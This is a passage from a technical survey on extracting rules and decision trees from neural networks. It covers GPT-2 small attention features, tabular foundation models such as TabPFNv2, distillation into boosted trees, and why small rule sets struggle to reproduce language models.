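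To extract the rules, they took the 100 earlier-word features that contribute most to an output feature and, for each, the 100 current-word features that pay it the most attention. They ranked these 10,000 pairs by weight or by gradient and joined the best ones with "or". Most features needed around 100 skip-gram rules for a good description. In later layers, the rules fitted less well and needed more terms. The test was fairly easy, though, because it used only the 100 texts that activated each feature most strongly and 100 that did not activate it at all.

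GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each. At 100 rules per feature, that sample alone would require up to 1.44 million rules, which don't cover the feedforward layers between the attention layers. The conditions in the first layer's rules refer to actual words, but those in later layers refer to features that need descriptions of their own. The rules would therefore have to be substituted into one another, which is the step at which DeepRED ran out of memory.

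### Foundation models for tables

Tables, unlike text, have named features. A tabular foundation model is a network that takes a table of labelled examples and an unlabelled row, and predicts the row's label with no training on the task. For example, a lender could supply 1,000 past applicants and one new one. But the table is part of the input, so the same applicant can get a different answer if the lender supplies other past cases. A tree extracted for one table would describe only what the network does with that table.

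Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, looked for short rules that would hold across tables. They called a rule a faithful surrogate if it passed four tests:

1. Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's, averaged over the data sets.
2. Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
3. Its answers agree with the model's at a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8.
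4. It still works after an intervention that keeps only the parts of the network named in the rule.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for the baseline problem that affects plain fidelity. The tree that refuses everyone agrees with the strict lender's network on 91% of applicants, but chance agreement is also 91%, so its kappa is 0. The fourth test is stricter than the usual measures of fidelity, because a rule can match a model's outputs without matching its mechanism, as the tree of shortcuts for the VPN classifier did.

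The researchers examined three models and found rules for two of them that passed on most of the 49 data sets. TabPFNv2 behaves as if each row of the table voted for its own label, with votes weighted by the attention in one late layer, and this rule passed on 40. TabICLv2 behaves as if it averaged the representations of each class and chose the nearest average, and this rule passed on 43. The best rule for the third model, Mitra, was also a vote, but it failed because its accuracy was 4.5 points below the model's. When the researchers made all attention weights in TabPFNv2's voting layer equal, the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the same as always choosing the most common class.

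The rules are short, but their inputs are attention weights and class averages rather than the columns of the table. The layers below compute these inputs and remain unexplained, just as the convolutional layers do beneath a tree over filters. Biloš and colleagues state that the rules "are not claims about internal computation" and value them for the failures they predict. For instance, flipping the labels of the rows that receive the most attention corrupts TabPFNv2's vote.

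### Trees that replace the model

*Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) distils several tabular foundation models into gradient-boosted trees for faster prediction. Relabelling the training data with the model's predictions, as TREPAN does, fails here because the model has the training table as input, labels included. It returns the known label for a training row with near certainty, so the trees learn nothing new. Tanna and colleagues therefore split the table into five parts and labelled each part with a model that had only the other four as input.

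On 153 data sets, the trees distilled from the strongest source model had an average AUC of 0.882, compared with 0.908 for the source, and took 1.9 milliseconds per prediction instead of 151. The paper reports that the trees reached 96.5% of the AUC of the best source model on each data set. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the trees kept about 94% of the strongest source model's advantage over guessing. Boosted trees trained directly on the labels reached 0.876. The distilled trees beat them by 0.011 on data sets with at most 21 features and by 0.001 on those with more. On one data set with 1,558 features, the source model did worse than ordinary boosted trees, and the distilled trees did worse still.

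AUC measures success against the true labels, so these figures don't show how often the trees and the source model agree. The result is also too large for anyone to read, with 300 trees of up to 64 leaves each. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) announces a similar engine that converts the model into a small network or a tree ensemble, and reports that it preserves most of the accuracy. In Zhou's terms, both projects aim to build a better small model, not to explain the large one.

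A tree can also use a language model at every node. In *Tree Prompting* (Morris, Singh and colleagues, 2023), each node is a prompt, and the model's answer determines the next branch. With GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the trees averaged 82.9% accuracy on 13 text classification tasks with about nine prompts per text, while a single prompt with examples averaged 69.7%. In the standard version, the prompts are random sets of examples, which Morris and colleagues admit are hard to interpret. Another version uses questions, such as whether the emotion in a tweet is love, so anyone can follow a path through the tree. But the tree is a new classifier, and the path doesn't explain how the language model answered any of the questions.

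### Weighing the causes

As of October 2026, J-Miner comes closest to showing that a few rules can explain a language model, but it handles only one classification task at a time. No small tree or rule set seems to reproduce what a general language model does. Some explanations for this have much more evidence than others.

The claim that a tree must be large to copy a language model is partly proved. A tree that gives one fixed answer at each leaf needs at least as many leaves as there are different answers. If a model names the capitals of 190 countries, a tree that copies it needs about 190 leaves for those questions alone, and more for questions about currencies or languages. A single unit can also require thousands of leaves, as the 8-of-15 example showed. These proofs apply only to exact copies, and results for approximate copies on narrow tasks are encouraging. J-Miner's rules with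 five conditions had an average fidelity of 86.0%, only 2.8 points less than the weighted sums. It is still a conjecture that a useful approximation of a whole language model must be enormous, though the number of rules for GPT-2 small's attention heads suggests it.

Fidelity is undefined for free text until someone decides which replies count as the same. There is also some evidence from classifiers that more labels make copying harder. ECLAIRE did worst when classifying the 26 letters of the alphabet, and the correlation between TabPFNv2 and its voting rule falls from 0.93 with two classes to 0.80 with ten. J-Miner's results are less clear. Its rules matched 86.3% of decisions when sorting requests to a voice assistant into seven types, but only 66.0% for three classes of hate speech, hardly more than the 65.3% that word rules matched. The hate speech classifier was only 62.2% accurate,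 so a noisy task can matter more than the number of labels.

The most common explanation is that language models spread each concept over many units, and the evidence for it is mixed. Concepts are spread this way, but J-Miner handled the problem by translating the activations into words, so distribution alone doesn't prevent extraction. Friedman and colleagues suspect that their rules fit the later layers badly because the autoencoder features are the wrong ones to build rules from, and they propose training the features to keep the rules short. Nobody has shown that any set of features would make the rules for a whole model short.

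Implausible queries are the explanation with the weakest support. The evidence comes mainly from tabular problems such as Craven's telephone task, and no experiment described here tests the explanation on language models. The problem may even be easier to solve for text than for tables, because another language model can write any number of realistic reviews. Queries that follow a path through a tree would be harder to produce. Extending a rule over J-Miner's variables, for example, would require reviews in which "amazing" is on and "worse" is off, and the only way to check a review is to run it through the classifier.

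The rules are narrow. Gao and colleagues chose new variables and weights for every classifier, tested them on texts from the same data set, and described the rules as "checkpoint-specific, distribution-bounded approximations". A checkpoint is one saved version of a network, so further training could make a rule out of date. Biloš and colleagues applied each tabular model's rule to the others. The vote, which suits TabPFNv2, lowered TabICLv2's accuracy by about 40 points, and the nearest average lowered TabPFNv2's by 33, even though both models take the same tables and are about equally accurate. A chatbot moves between thousands of tasks, sometimes within one conversation. Even if each task had a short rule set, recognising which task a message belongs to would require understanding the message.
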